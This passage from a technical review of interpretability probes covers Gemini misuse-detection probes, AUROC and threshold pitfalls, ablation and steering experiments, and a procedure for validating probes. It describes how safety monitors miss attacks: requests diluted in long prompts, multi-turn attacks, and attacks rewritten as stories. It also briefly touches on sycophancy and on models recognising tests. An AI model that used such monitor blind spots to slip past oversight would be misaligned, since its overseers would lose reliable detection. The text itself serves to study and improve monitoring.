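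At the first token, nothing has been written yet, so position can't explain the result, but the prompt can. If the prompt specifies 500 words, the probe may be decoding that number. This would also explain why the probe worked best on the LARFT-trained model. When a model follows length instructions more closely, the requested length predicts the actual length better, so the probe can improve even if the hidden states represent the requested length no better than before. A fair baseline would predict the actual length from the requested length alone. A stronger test would use prompts that don't mention length and check whether the probe can distinguish long answers from short ones at the same token position.

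### Misuse probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of probes prepared for a deployed model. It describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect misuse, specifically requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

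They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in memory. For the long tests, they combined requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones had an attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They also tested conversations that begin innocently and turn into attacks, and conversations about security that stay harmless.

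| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Attack conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention, maximum at test time | 44.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 2.7% |
| Attention within windows, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
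| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

The errors on long prompts follow the pattern of the worked example. Probes that use the mean or ordinary attention miss a short harmful request surrounded by harmless code, because the code dilutes it. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, attention pooling flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks, although they write that it raises too many alarms on long contexts. A probe that took the maximum caught every attack but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. Other probes that took a maximum flagged between 1.9% and 82% of the harmless prompts, depending on their training and number of attention heads.

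The probe they selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. On long prompts, it did about as well as an attention probe trained on such prompts, though training that probe took 22 times the resources. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best, tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers examined two of them. Both computed something close to the maximum, and the better one performed about as well as the selected probe.

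The ordinary attention probe design missed 88% of long attacks, but it was among the best on a set of public classification tasks with the open model Gemma-2-9B, with a median AUROC of 0.98. The training and test data for those tasks came from the same source, and a test on such familiar data would not have shown the need for a different design.

Windows didn't make the probes reliable on conversations. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, and the probes that missed few of them flagged most harmless conversations about security. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more data might help. A request may also be harder to detect when each part looks harmless on its own, because no single window contains the evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them.

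Kramár and colleagues suggest using the probe as a filter that classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. When it passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide. All these figures come from prepared test sets and don't show how the probes perform on live traffic. Kramár and colleagues also point to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which uses probes that read every layer to detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

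Pooling can dilute the signal from a wrong name in a long biography as easily as the signal from a harmful request in a code repository, so the results on pooling probably matter for uncertainty probes too. However, the Gemini probes read only prompts, so ten-token windows may not suit a model's own answers. Developers who use a probe's score to train the model also risk making the probe unreliable.

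### When AUROC hides a failure

A monitor flags an answer when its score crosses a threshold, but AUROC doesn't measure how well any particular threshold works. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones. If every score is 0.5 higher in longer conversations, the AUROC within those conversations is still 0.92, but the same threshold flags 13% of the right answers and 81% of the wrong ones.

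| | Usual scores | 0.5 higher | 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Right answers flagged | 5% | 13% | 2% |
| Wrong answers caught | 64% | 81% | 44% |

With 10,000 right answers a day, the number of false alarms rises from about 500 to nearly 1,300, while the AUROC stays the same. A downward shift is harder to notice, because the monitor raises fewer alarms while it misses more than half of the errors. Testing on a mixture of short and long conversations would hardly help, because the AUROC of the whole set is still 0.915 if half of them have the higher scores.

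Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on logic puzzles and applied it to AIME, a set of difficult competition maths problems. Its AUROC was 0.81, slightly better than the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME itself. But its calibration error, the average gap between the probability it gave and the share of answers that were right, was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the probe trained on AIME. They propose stopping the model's reasoning as soon as the probe is confident enough in an intermediate answer, which saved up to 24% of the tokens on familiar data without loss of accuracy. With probabilities that are off by 0.31 on average, the same confidence threshold could stop the model at a wrong answer or let it continue long after a right one.

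An offset that grows with length would be especially misleading in long sessions, where the temporal-awareness project wants to use a probe as an early warning. *Can we read a model's sense of time?*, another undated page from the project, describes models repeating the same kind of task. One model's accuracy declined steadily, another's improved and a third's stayed level. If the probe's score rose with the number of turns, whatever the models were doing, it would eventually cross a fixed threshold and raise the alarm for all three.

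Operators of a misuse monitor can correct such an offset without labels. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of conversations flagged at each length is close to the false-alarm rate at that length. Operators can keep this rate constant by setting a separate threshold for each length. This doesn't work for an uncertainty monitor, because wrong answers are common. The monitor may flag more of the long answers because of the offset or because more of them are wrong, and finding out which requires correctness labels for a sample of answers at each length.

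## Interventions: does the model use what the probe reads

A probe can beat every baseline, work on new data, and still read something that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, which accuracy scores can't measure, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and check whether the output changes. These experiments can mislead, because the change may remove too little of what the probe reads or disrupt more than the researcher intended.

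### Four ways to change a hidden state

For example, the answer to "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" is 99. Suppose a probe reads dates along a direction u of length 1, so its reading for a hidden state h is u·h.

Ablation removes the component of h along that direction:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

The reading is now zero, and the rest of the model runs on h′. The formula h′ = h − UᵀUh removes several directions at once, where the rows of the matrix U are those directions, made perpendicular to each other and scaled to length 1. If the answers get worse, something along those directions mattered. If they don't, the model may not use those directions, or it may get the same information from somewhere else.

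Steering adds a direction instead:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the answers shift as predicted, v can influence the output. That doesn't show that it normally does, since a strong enough push can give the hidden state values that it never has in ordinary text.

Swapping needs a second prompt. With "May 22nd" in place of "June 22nd", the answer to the question is 68. The researcher runs both prompts and inserts the second prompt's component into the first:

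h₁′ = h₁ + UᵀU(h₂ − h₁)

If the model now answers 68, the subspace carries the second date in a form that later layers can use. This test is more demanding than ablation because the model has to produce one particular new answer, which damage alone would not cause. Researchers also use activation patching, which swaps whole hidden states or the whole output of one part of the network.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains U so that such swaps produce the expected answers, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to find their direction for verb tense.

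### Readable but not needed

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used ablation to test whether BERT needs grammatical information, such as parts of speech, to predict words. Removing one probe's directions is rarely enough, because a second probe can often find the same property along other directions. The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until the classifiers did no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

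A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much worse BERT's word predictions became when that property was removed. For example, linear probes could read where phrases began and ended, but removing that information made practically no difference to the predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt the predictions much more than removing random directions.

The method removes only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers might still extract the property in another way. For properties with many labels, it also removes hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which probably removes other information too.

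### A date probe that Gemma can do without

Fadnavis and colleagues report a much larger gap between how well a probe reads a quantity and how much the model uses what the probe reads. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model that correctly answered 42% of their questions about the number of days between two dates. They trained a ridge regression on the hidden states of layer 1, and it predicted the sine and cosine of the day of the year with an R² of 0.981. Removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, which is within the variation they found when removing random subspaces.

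They then searched for the four-dimensional subspace whose removal makes the correct answer as improbable as possible, training on 232 questions and testing on 100 others. Removing this subspace lowered accuracy from 42% to zero. They call the method DAS, although it doesn't swap anything between prompts.

The average angle between the two subspaces was 88°, as expected by chance. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads a direction unrelated to the model's computation. They also conclude that this is a general weakness of probes and that it undermines plans to use them as safety monitors.

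They repeated the experiment on three other models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unchanged | DAS subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44 | 0 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42 | 0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51 | 6 | 51.0 |

The original researchers ran all of these replications. They don't report the three other models' accuracy after removing the probe's directions, so the table shows a replication of only half of the result.

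The researchers repeated both removals on two other tasks with Gemma 2 2B. Removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy in single-digit addition, and it raised accuracy by 6 points on questions about moving along a number line. Removing a DAS subspace lowered accuracy by 68 points in addition and 20 points on the number-line questions. These tests were small, with 25 addition prompts and 60 number-line prompts, and the model normally got only a fifth of the number-line prompts right.

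### The angle does not predict the effect

Two small subspaces chosen at random in 2,304 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so the 88° angle can't show that the probe misses what the model uses. The researchers' comparisons confirm this. They removed several other subspaces from layer 1, most of which had four dimensions, and the angle expected by chance for that size is 87.6°.

| What they removed | Angle to the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
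|---|---|---|
| Date probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Directions of four successive linear probes | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| LEACE | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| Directions to which the loss is most sensitive | 85.3° | 5.0 |
| Directions in which hidden states vary most | 86.7° | 18.5 |

LEACE is a formula for removing everything a linear probe could read about a target. The subspace it removes and the directions of greatest variation lie at practically the same angle to the DAS subspace. Removing the LEACE subspace slightly improved accuracy, but removing the directions of greatest variation lowered it by 18.5 points, almost half the drop from removing the DAS subspace. The angle therefore adds no evidence to the ablation results, and the argument depends entirely on them.

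Fadnavis and colleagues also found angles near 90° for neural-network probes, for probes of months and seasons, and for date probes from all the other layers. These results have the same weakness. For the other layers, they compared each new probe with the DAS subspace from layer 1 and did not train a new subspace.

### Removing the reading without removing the date

The harmless ablation is the more reliable half of the result, but it may have removed very little of the date. A probe that could read only the month would already do well on this task. If it predicts the average sine and cosine for each month, and all months are equally long, then

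R² = (sin(π/12) / (π/12))² ≈ 0.977

The actual probe's 0.981 is barely higher. At layer 1, hidden states still mostly encode the individual tokens, so the probe may have read little beyond the name of the month.

Now suppose that the hidden state has one number for each month, which is 1 for the month in the prompt and 0 for the others. The probe's sine and cosine are two directions in this twelve-dimensional space. If we ablate both, a new linear probe for the sine and cosine would have an R² of zero. But the number for the correct month is still 0.83, and no other is above 0.17, so a later layer could still identify every month without error and calculate the number of days from it.

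The LEACE result doesn't exclude this, because the erasure also targeted the position in the year rather than the identity of the month. The researchers trained a classifier for the twelve months, but they kept only its four main directions and measured their angle. They did not report an ablation.

The date may also have survived in other tokens. The paper's implementation notes restrict the ablation to the token just before the answer, though its pseudocode does not. If the notes are right, the ablation left the hidden states at "March 15th" and "June 22nd" intact, and later layers could still retrieve the dates from them.

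Other experiments in the study suggest that later layers do bring in dates. Fadnavis and colleagues identified attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, whose weights favour dates about 30 or 61 days apart. Switching off ten of these heads together lowered the score by 17.2 points, although no single head mattered. Nearly all the effect came from four of them, mainly those in layers 11 and 12. It's less clear that these are the most important heads, because a second method of ranking heads by their effect on the answer had a rank correlation of only 0.035 with the first.

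### What the damaging subspace may contain

A search for the subspace where intervention does the most damage will find something the model depends on, but not necessarily the date calculation. It might find a signal that a number should come next. The study contains several pieces of evidence that this happened.

After the DAS subspace was removed, none of the model's answers began with a whole number. A model that had lost only information about dates should still answer with a number, usually a wrong one.

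Removing all four directions raised the loss, −log p for the correct answer, by 68.8, which makes the correct answer about 10³⁰ times less probable. Lost information cannot explain a rise this large. A model without any date information that assigned equal probability to 365 numbers would have a loss of log 365, or 5.9. Spreading probability evenly over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.5. The ablation must therefore have pushed probability away from the correct answer.

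Fadnavis and colleagues examined what the subspace contains using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many features, each active on only a few kinds of text. At layer 1, the features most aligned with the DAS subspace responded to "is" and other forms of "to be", more strongly in ordinary sentences than in questions about durations. The researchers describe these features as structural. The subspace accounted for 11.3% of the squared length of the hidden state at the final "is" and about 5% at the names of months, compared with 0.17% for a random subspace.

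Setting the subspace to zero is a drastic change if it has a large component that hardly varies between questions. Suppose that component is always close to 10 and the date shifts it by at most 1. Setting it to zero moves it by about 10, but replacing it with its average would move it by at most 1 and still remove the date. If accuracy also collapsed after that smaller change, it would be much better evidence that the model uses the date information in the subspace to calculate its answer.

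The researchers' best evidence against general damage comes from other tasks. Without the DAS subspace, the model's next token stayed the same on all 20 arithmetic prompts, all 20 trivia prompts and 17 of 20 everyday sentences. In a larger test, the model lost no accuracy on 80 sums and 80 counting questions, but its accuracy on questions about removing items fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. So the subspace can't be essential for every answer that contains a number, though it may still hold something specific to the wording of the duration questions.

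A test with new wording gives some support to that last possibility. Removing the subspace lowered accuracy from 36% to zero on the original type of question, but from 17.5% to 8.5% on differently worded comparisons. The remaining accuracy is surprising if the subspace holds the date calculation that both types need.

The amount removed doesn't explain the damage. Removing the DAS subspace took away 19% of the hidden state's length, while removing random subspaces took away only 4%, so the random control was not well matched. But removing 50 date-related features from the sparse autoencoder took away 58% of the length and lowered performance by only 11.5 points. The DAS subspace was stable, since training on two separate halves of the questions gave subspaces less than 15° apart. The token embeddings closest to it were those for January, February and March, which supports the idea that it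 relates to dates. Its alignment with the token "is" counts against this, and the study doesn't reconcile the two findings.

A swap would test the date explanation directly. If the subspace holds the dates, inserting the component from the May question should change the answer from 99 to 68. In their closest test, the researchers removed Qwen's own subspace and inserted date coordinates from Gemma. This restored 2.9% of the lost accuracy, compared with 0.7% when they shuffled the dates, but the difference was not statistically significant. A failed transfer between two models is weak evidence about whether a swap within one model would work.

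### An untrained network with an R² of 0.956

In the same study, Fadnavis and colleagues trained probes on eight copies of Pythia 1.4B from different stages of training. The R² for dates was 0.956 on the untrained model and 0.998 on the last copy. They conclude that the probe reflects the number of dimensions available and not anything the model has learned.

The high score before training is a fair warning. The calculation for months shows that a probe can score 0.977 with little more than a separate weight for each month, and random token vectors allow that. But the later rise is not negligible, though the researchers suggest it is. Training cut the share of variance that the probe fails to predict from 4.4% to 0.2%, so it made the exact date much easier to read.

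Other measures changed more with training. The share of the similarity pattern between dates that follows a single yearly cycle rose from 0.2% to 6.3%. The number of heads that seemed to favour particular intervals between dates fell from 133 to 62, so most of those in the untrained network were accidental. The head count, like the probe's R², is therefore not reliable evidence of learning without a comparison to an untrained copy.

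### What the result means for monitors

To show the danger for monitors, Fadnavis and colleagues altered hidden states so that the DAS component matched a date 71 days off on average, while the date probe was wrong by only 5.7 days. The design guaranteed much of this gap, because they had first made the probe's directions exactly perpendicular to the DAS subspace, so changing the DAS component could not change the probe's reading. They also calculated the 71 days from the position in the subspace, not from the model's answers, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have got the number of days wrong.

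Removing the DAS subspace instead shifted the original date probe's reading by 16.7 days, compared with 5.9 days for random subspaces, so the probe was at least somewhat sensitive to the change.

In another experiment, closer to an uncertainty monitor, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's loss on a question would be above or below the median. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, and its direction was at 88.4° to the DAS subspace. They count this as another blind spot, but an error monitor doesn't have to read a direction that the model uses. A fairer criticism is that the probe may detect only how hard a question looks.

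They also developed an error signal for questions about dates in medical texts. Their algorithm measures how much of a date token's hidden state lies outside the 12 directions in which dates vary most. They describe the signal as derived from the subspace the model uses, but the algorithm doesn't involve the DAS subspace. On 979 questions, the signal's AUROC for wrong answers was 0.63, slightly below the 0.67 for the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens.

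### Time horizons in Qwen3-4B

In their work on time horizons, by contrast, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the direction from a probe did influence the model. They studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 weighs near against distant payoffs, using 500 pairs of prompts that state a time horizon and 500 pairs that only imply one.

To find the parts of the network that matter, they patched activations between 71 pairs of prompts with different horizons, and used gradients to estimate the effects of many more components. They report that their methods agree on layers 17 to 35, but this agreement is loose, since that range covers more than half of the model's 36 layers. But the attention component of layer 24 stood out in every method that didn't rely on probes.

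Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that the direction for the time horizon varies with position in the prompt. It becomes stable only at the turn boundary, the few tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. At the first of these tokens, the hidden states for short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily, but by the last they were clearly separate. The researchers see the boundary as the point where the model converts a continuous horizon into a choice between two options. The separation is not very surprising, because the last token comes directly before the answer, so its hidden state has to contain the coming choice in some form.

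Steering at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term completion 3.4-fold, with the log odds rising from 0.17 to 1.39. For a single choice, this would mean a rise in the probability of the long-term option from about 54% to 80%. In the deepest layer with reported scores, the same steering strength still doubled the odds. In open-ended answers, the model shifted from immediate problems towards long-term strategy. The best result came at a strength of 50, close to the strength of 60 at which the quality of the text suffered.

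Without a deadline, the model's preference stayed the same when the order of the options changed. In the deadline test, however, it chose the option that could not pay out in time in 47% to 53% of cases. Raising the later reward from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. A model that always chose the option in the same position would produce this result if each option came first equally often.

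Among 29 other models, only advanced commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to follow a simple rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

These results are consistent with each other if the direction can push the model towards long-term answers but plays little part in checking a deadline. They also count against the idea that probes generally find directions that don't influence the model. But steering can't settle whether the model normally uses a direction, because a strong push may work even along one the model hardly uses by itself.

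### Heads that connect years to facts

Researchers can also switch off parts of the network without choosing a direction in the hidden states. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model recall facts that change over time, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004. For each fact and year, they removed the connections that contributed little to the correct answer. In Llama-2-7B-chat, two of the 1,024 heads remained for almost all the facts that depend on the year but for none of the facts that don't, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit.

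They set the output of these heads to zero and measured the average probability of the correct answer, in percent.

| Model | Facts tied to a year | The same, heads off | Unchanging facts | The same, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 29.7 | 25.6 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 22.4 | 19.8 | 62.7 | 62.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 | 26.0 | 59.8 | 60.6 |

The loss is limited to facts tied to a year, and scores on general trivia questions fell by less than one point. This selectivity is better evidence that the heads have a specific function than the loss alone would be. But the models kept between 73% and 88% of their original probability on the year-dependent facts, so these heads can't be the only way the models get from a year to a fact. When Park and colleagues selected heads less strictly, they found more that appeared only for such facts, which they call backups. The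 comparison with unchanging facts is also slightly uneven, because the models were much less sure of the year-dependent facts, and small disturbances may affect uncertain answers more.

The heads were also active when the prompt identified the year by an event, such as the Summer Olympics in Athens. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads respond to time and not only to numbers. They could change which year's answer the model gave by adding to the heads' activity. These results don't show that a date probe reads what the heads transmit. Testing that would require removing the probe's directions from the heads' output and checking whether the model gets worse at recalling the same facts.

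### A proposed check for safety probes

Developers of safety probes often show that a direction detects a behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour. An independent researcher has proposed also requiring that removing the direction make the behaviour less frequent. If it doesn't, the developer should not treat the direction as a way to control the model.

The researcher tested the effect of removing directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each direction came from either the difference between class averages or logistic regression. On Gemma-2, removing the logistic-regression direction reduced refusals, but removing the difference-of-averages direction raised them by three points. On Llama-3, removing the difference-of-averages direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no effect. A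 direction can therefore pass detection and steering tests and still fail the removal test. The researcher also proposes a rule for choosing between directions in advance. It chose correctly in all 22 cases, but the researcher set its threshold on the same data.

The check is useful for anyone who wants to suppress a behaviour, but a probe used only to raise an alarm doesn't need to pass it. The check can't rule out that the model uses a direction, because later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed, as the researcher acknowledges.

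### When the intervention creates the effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can succeed even if the model never uses the subspace in ordinary runs. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is −1 for past years and 1 for future years, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but raising it to 1 would make later layers switch to the future tense. Swapping either number between a past and a future prompt changes nothing.

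Now swap along the diagonal, u = (1, 1)/√2. The past prompt has the hidden state (−1, 0) and the future prompt (1, 0), so the change is

(u · (2, 0)) u = (1, 1)

and the past prompt's hidden state becomes (0, 1). The tense changes as predicted. The first number supplied the information about the year, and the diagonal carried it into a second number that the model never uses for this purpose. DAS would choose this direction because it works, and a test on new pairs of prompts would confirm it. Van Adrichem and colleagues' direction for verb tense could in principle have this problem too.

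The more general problem is that the state (0, 1) never occurs in ordinary text. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that common interventions often move hidden states outside their normal range. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers don't respond to them. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, so the output reflects the intervention and not the model's usual computation. Ablating a date circle also moves hidden states outside their normal range, because it puts them all at the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any date.

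Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared methods of intervention in *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They measured completeness, how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, how well it leaves other properties alone. They combined the two as a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. With a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3, for example, it is

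2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45

Every method Canby and colleagues tested lost selectivity as it gained completeness. In the study of date questions, removing the probe's directions may have been too incomplete to hurt the model, and removing the DAS subspace may have been too unselective to show where the model calculates with dates. Fadnavis and colleagues write that their comparison with random subspaces avoids the weaknesses Canby and colleagues found, but it only shows how much damage an arbitrary ablation does. It doesn't measure completeness or selectivity.

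## How to decide whether a probe reads real internal structure

Saying that a probe "reads real internal structure" could mean that it predicts a quantity well, that it detects a quantity the model encodes, or that it detects something the model uses to produce its output. Philosophers have proposed criteria that help separate these meanings.

### Criteria for representation and belief

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property of the input. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the states must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding treats the criteria as building blocks rather than a strict definition, and the evidence for each as a matter of degree.

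A probe that succeeds on held-out data is enough to show that a model's activations contain the information. Showing that the model uses it requires an ablation that meets two conditions. The ablation must reduce how much of the information later layers could recover by any plausible method, not only how much one probe can recover, and it must leave other properties roughly unchanged. The output must then get worse in the expected way. After "the man with the children", for example, a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still distinguishes singular from plural, however much its score has dropped. Fadnavis and colleagues' removal of a subspace from Gemma 2 2B does badly by this standard, because the model's answers no longer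 began with a number at all.

The test for misrepresentation uses the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives 98 as the number of days between March 15th and June 22nd, one too few, and a probe reads June 21st from its hidden state. If that wrong date caused the error, correcting the hidden state to June 22nd should change the answer to 99. If the answer stays at 98, the error probably arose elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures. The test is useful either way, because an intervention that merely disrupts the model is unlikely to correct a wrong answer.

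Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which suit probes for truth and uncertainty. Accuracy means that the probe is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence means that the probe's readings are consistent, so that a statement and its negation get opposite readings and a rephrasing gets the same one. Uniformity means that the same way of reading the model works across subjects. Use is much the same as Harding's criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant, since anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

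Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was accurate but not coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein note that its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60% when the data included negations, even after it had trained on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" is nearly as coherent a property as "this is true". The uncertainty probes in ProbeDrift were accurate on familiar data but far from uniform. The date probe for Gemma 2 2B met the information criterion, but the ablation gave no evidence that the model uses that information.

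The same criteria suggest two easy checks for temporal probes, neither of which requires knowing whether the model uses the date. A date probe should give the same reading for "22 June" and "June 22nd", and it should not date the end of a war before its beginning.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A researcher or developer might make any of these claims about a probe:

- Prediction: the probe predicts the target on a stated kind of data.
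- Encoding: the hidden states carry the target itself, and not only something that varies with it.
- Use: the model's output depends on what the probe reads.

Testing a probe on held-out data can support the claim that it predicts a quantity on that kind of data. The claim that the hidden states encode the quantity also needs baselines and data in which the confounds no longer vary with the target. Only an intervention can support the claim that the model uses the quantity. The hidden states may still encode the quantity on new data where the old probe no longer predicts it, so the encoding claim can be true even when the prediction claim is false.

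A monitor may need only the claim that its probe predicts the target on the data where it will run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a probe detecting only a correlate of its target can be good enough if the correlation also holds on the data where people apply it. So an error monitor may rely on question difficulty, provided that it works on the questions it will face and beats a simpler estimate of difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends treating probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions. That is good advice for explaining a model's behaviour, but a monitor doesn't always need those tests.

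### A procedure, and what each step can miss

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive. A researcher who wants to make only the prediction claim can leave out the intervention.

| Step | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the rival explanations | A claim that changes to suit the results | Rivals that nobody thought of |
| 2. Split the data by entity, template and source | Recognition of names or templates from training | Confounds that occur in every source |
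| 3. Fit baselines | Accuracy that the text or the architecture already provides | Cues that the baselines can't express |
| 4. Match or vary each confound | Reliance on that confound | Reliance on a different one |
| 5. Test on graded shifts | A probe that works only on familiar data | Shifts outside the test |
| 6. Refit after each shift | A misaligned probe that looks like lost information | A new confound in the new data |
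| 7. Intervene, with random directions as a control | A direction with no effect on the output | Copies of the signal elsewhere, and general damage |
| 8. Fix the layer and threshold, then run the final test | A score inflated by choosing the best of many | Wrong labels |

Rival explanations for a probe's score are easiest to list before anyone has seen the score. For a probe of time horizon, they include words such as "tomorrow" and "decades". For a probe of uncertainty, they include difficulty, topic and answer length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) describes a rival explanation that affects both kinds of probe. If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, nearly all the right answers concern the past, and a probe for correctness may only be detecting recent dates. The paper's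 benchmark, ConfabQA, therefore includes 153 obscure questions about the past alongside 143 well-known and 488 post-cutoff questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 33% of the obscure questions correctly, compared with 62% of the well-known and 19% of the post-cutoff questions.

The split should match the claim, since a test on new names in old templates supports a claim about new names only.

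As baselines, Kazei fitted four predictors without access to the hidden states, using word counts, numerical features of the question, its domain and its category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff). He then compared a probe at the end of the prompt with the best of the four. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correctness outperformed the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between test folds. A probe that separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers outperformed it by 7.4 points on the same model and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. These results give some support to the claim that Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states encode upcoming refusal, but hardly any to the claim that they encode correctness.

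A probe that reads the hidden states after the model has answered needs a baseline that also uses the answer. In one test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The wrong answers were often fragments, which can be recognized without a probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a rule based only on length beat two kinds of probe in all 20 runs of one comparison. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires both a control task with random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences.

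Matching removes a confound by holding it constant. When Kazei kept only questions about the past, so that the cutoff could no longer help the probe, the correctness probe's margin over the best baseline was 3.0 points, still within the noise. With several possible confounds, matching on all of them may leave too little data. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) explains an alternative, conditional probing, which pairs the hidden state with a control variable, such as the identity of the word, to check whether the hidden state adds any information beyond that variable.

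Other confounds are part of the prompt's design, so a test of the probe has to vary that design. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 directions for each model that are meant to show whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Each direction came from a different pair of phrasings for "this is a test" and "this is ordinary use", with the same task text throughout. Directions built from the same pair of phrasings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so they were practically identical. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the phrasing.

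More examples would not have helped, because each would have repeated the same phrasing. Noël estimates that comparing models would take about nine phrasings, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. The same problem could affect a time-horizon probe trained on a single way of writing "short-term" and "long-term". Such a probe should be trained on several phrasings and tested on others kept out of training.

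### Shifts, refitting and interventions

A graded series of shifts might begin with new entities and continue with new templates, a new source and finally a new task. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which change causes a failure. ProbeDrift could not show this because its shifts mixed several changes. The conditions in which the probe is meant to be used, such as long answers, belong in the series even if they are hard to label.

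After each shift, the researcher scores the old probe and then fits a new one to part of the new data, as Stacey and colleagues did. If both fail, the information may be gone or in a form that this kind of probe can't read. If only the old one fails, the researcher should refit the baselines too, in case the new probe relies on a new confound.

Even if the old probe still works on new data, comparing it with a refitted probe shows how much it has lost. Kazei transferred correctness probes between ConfabQA and two sets of trivia questions without refitting. On Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common class, but on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B the transfer collapsed. One small model may therefore have a signal for correctness that is uniform across datasets while another does not.

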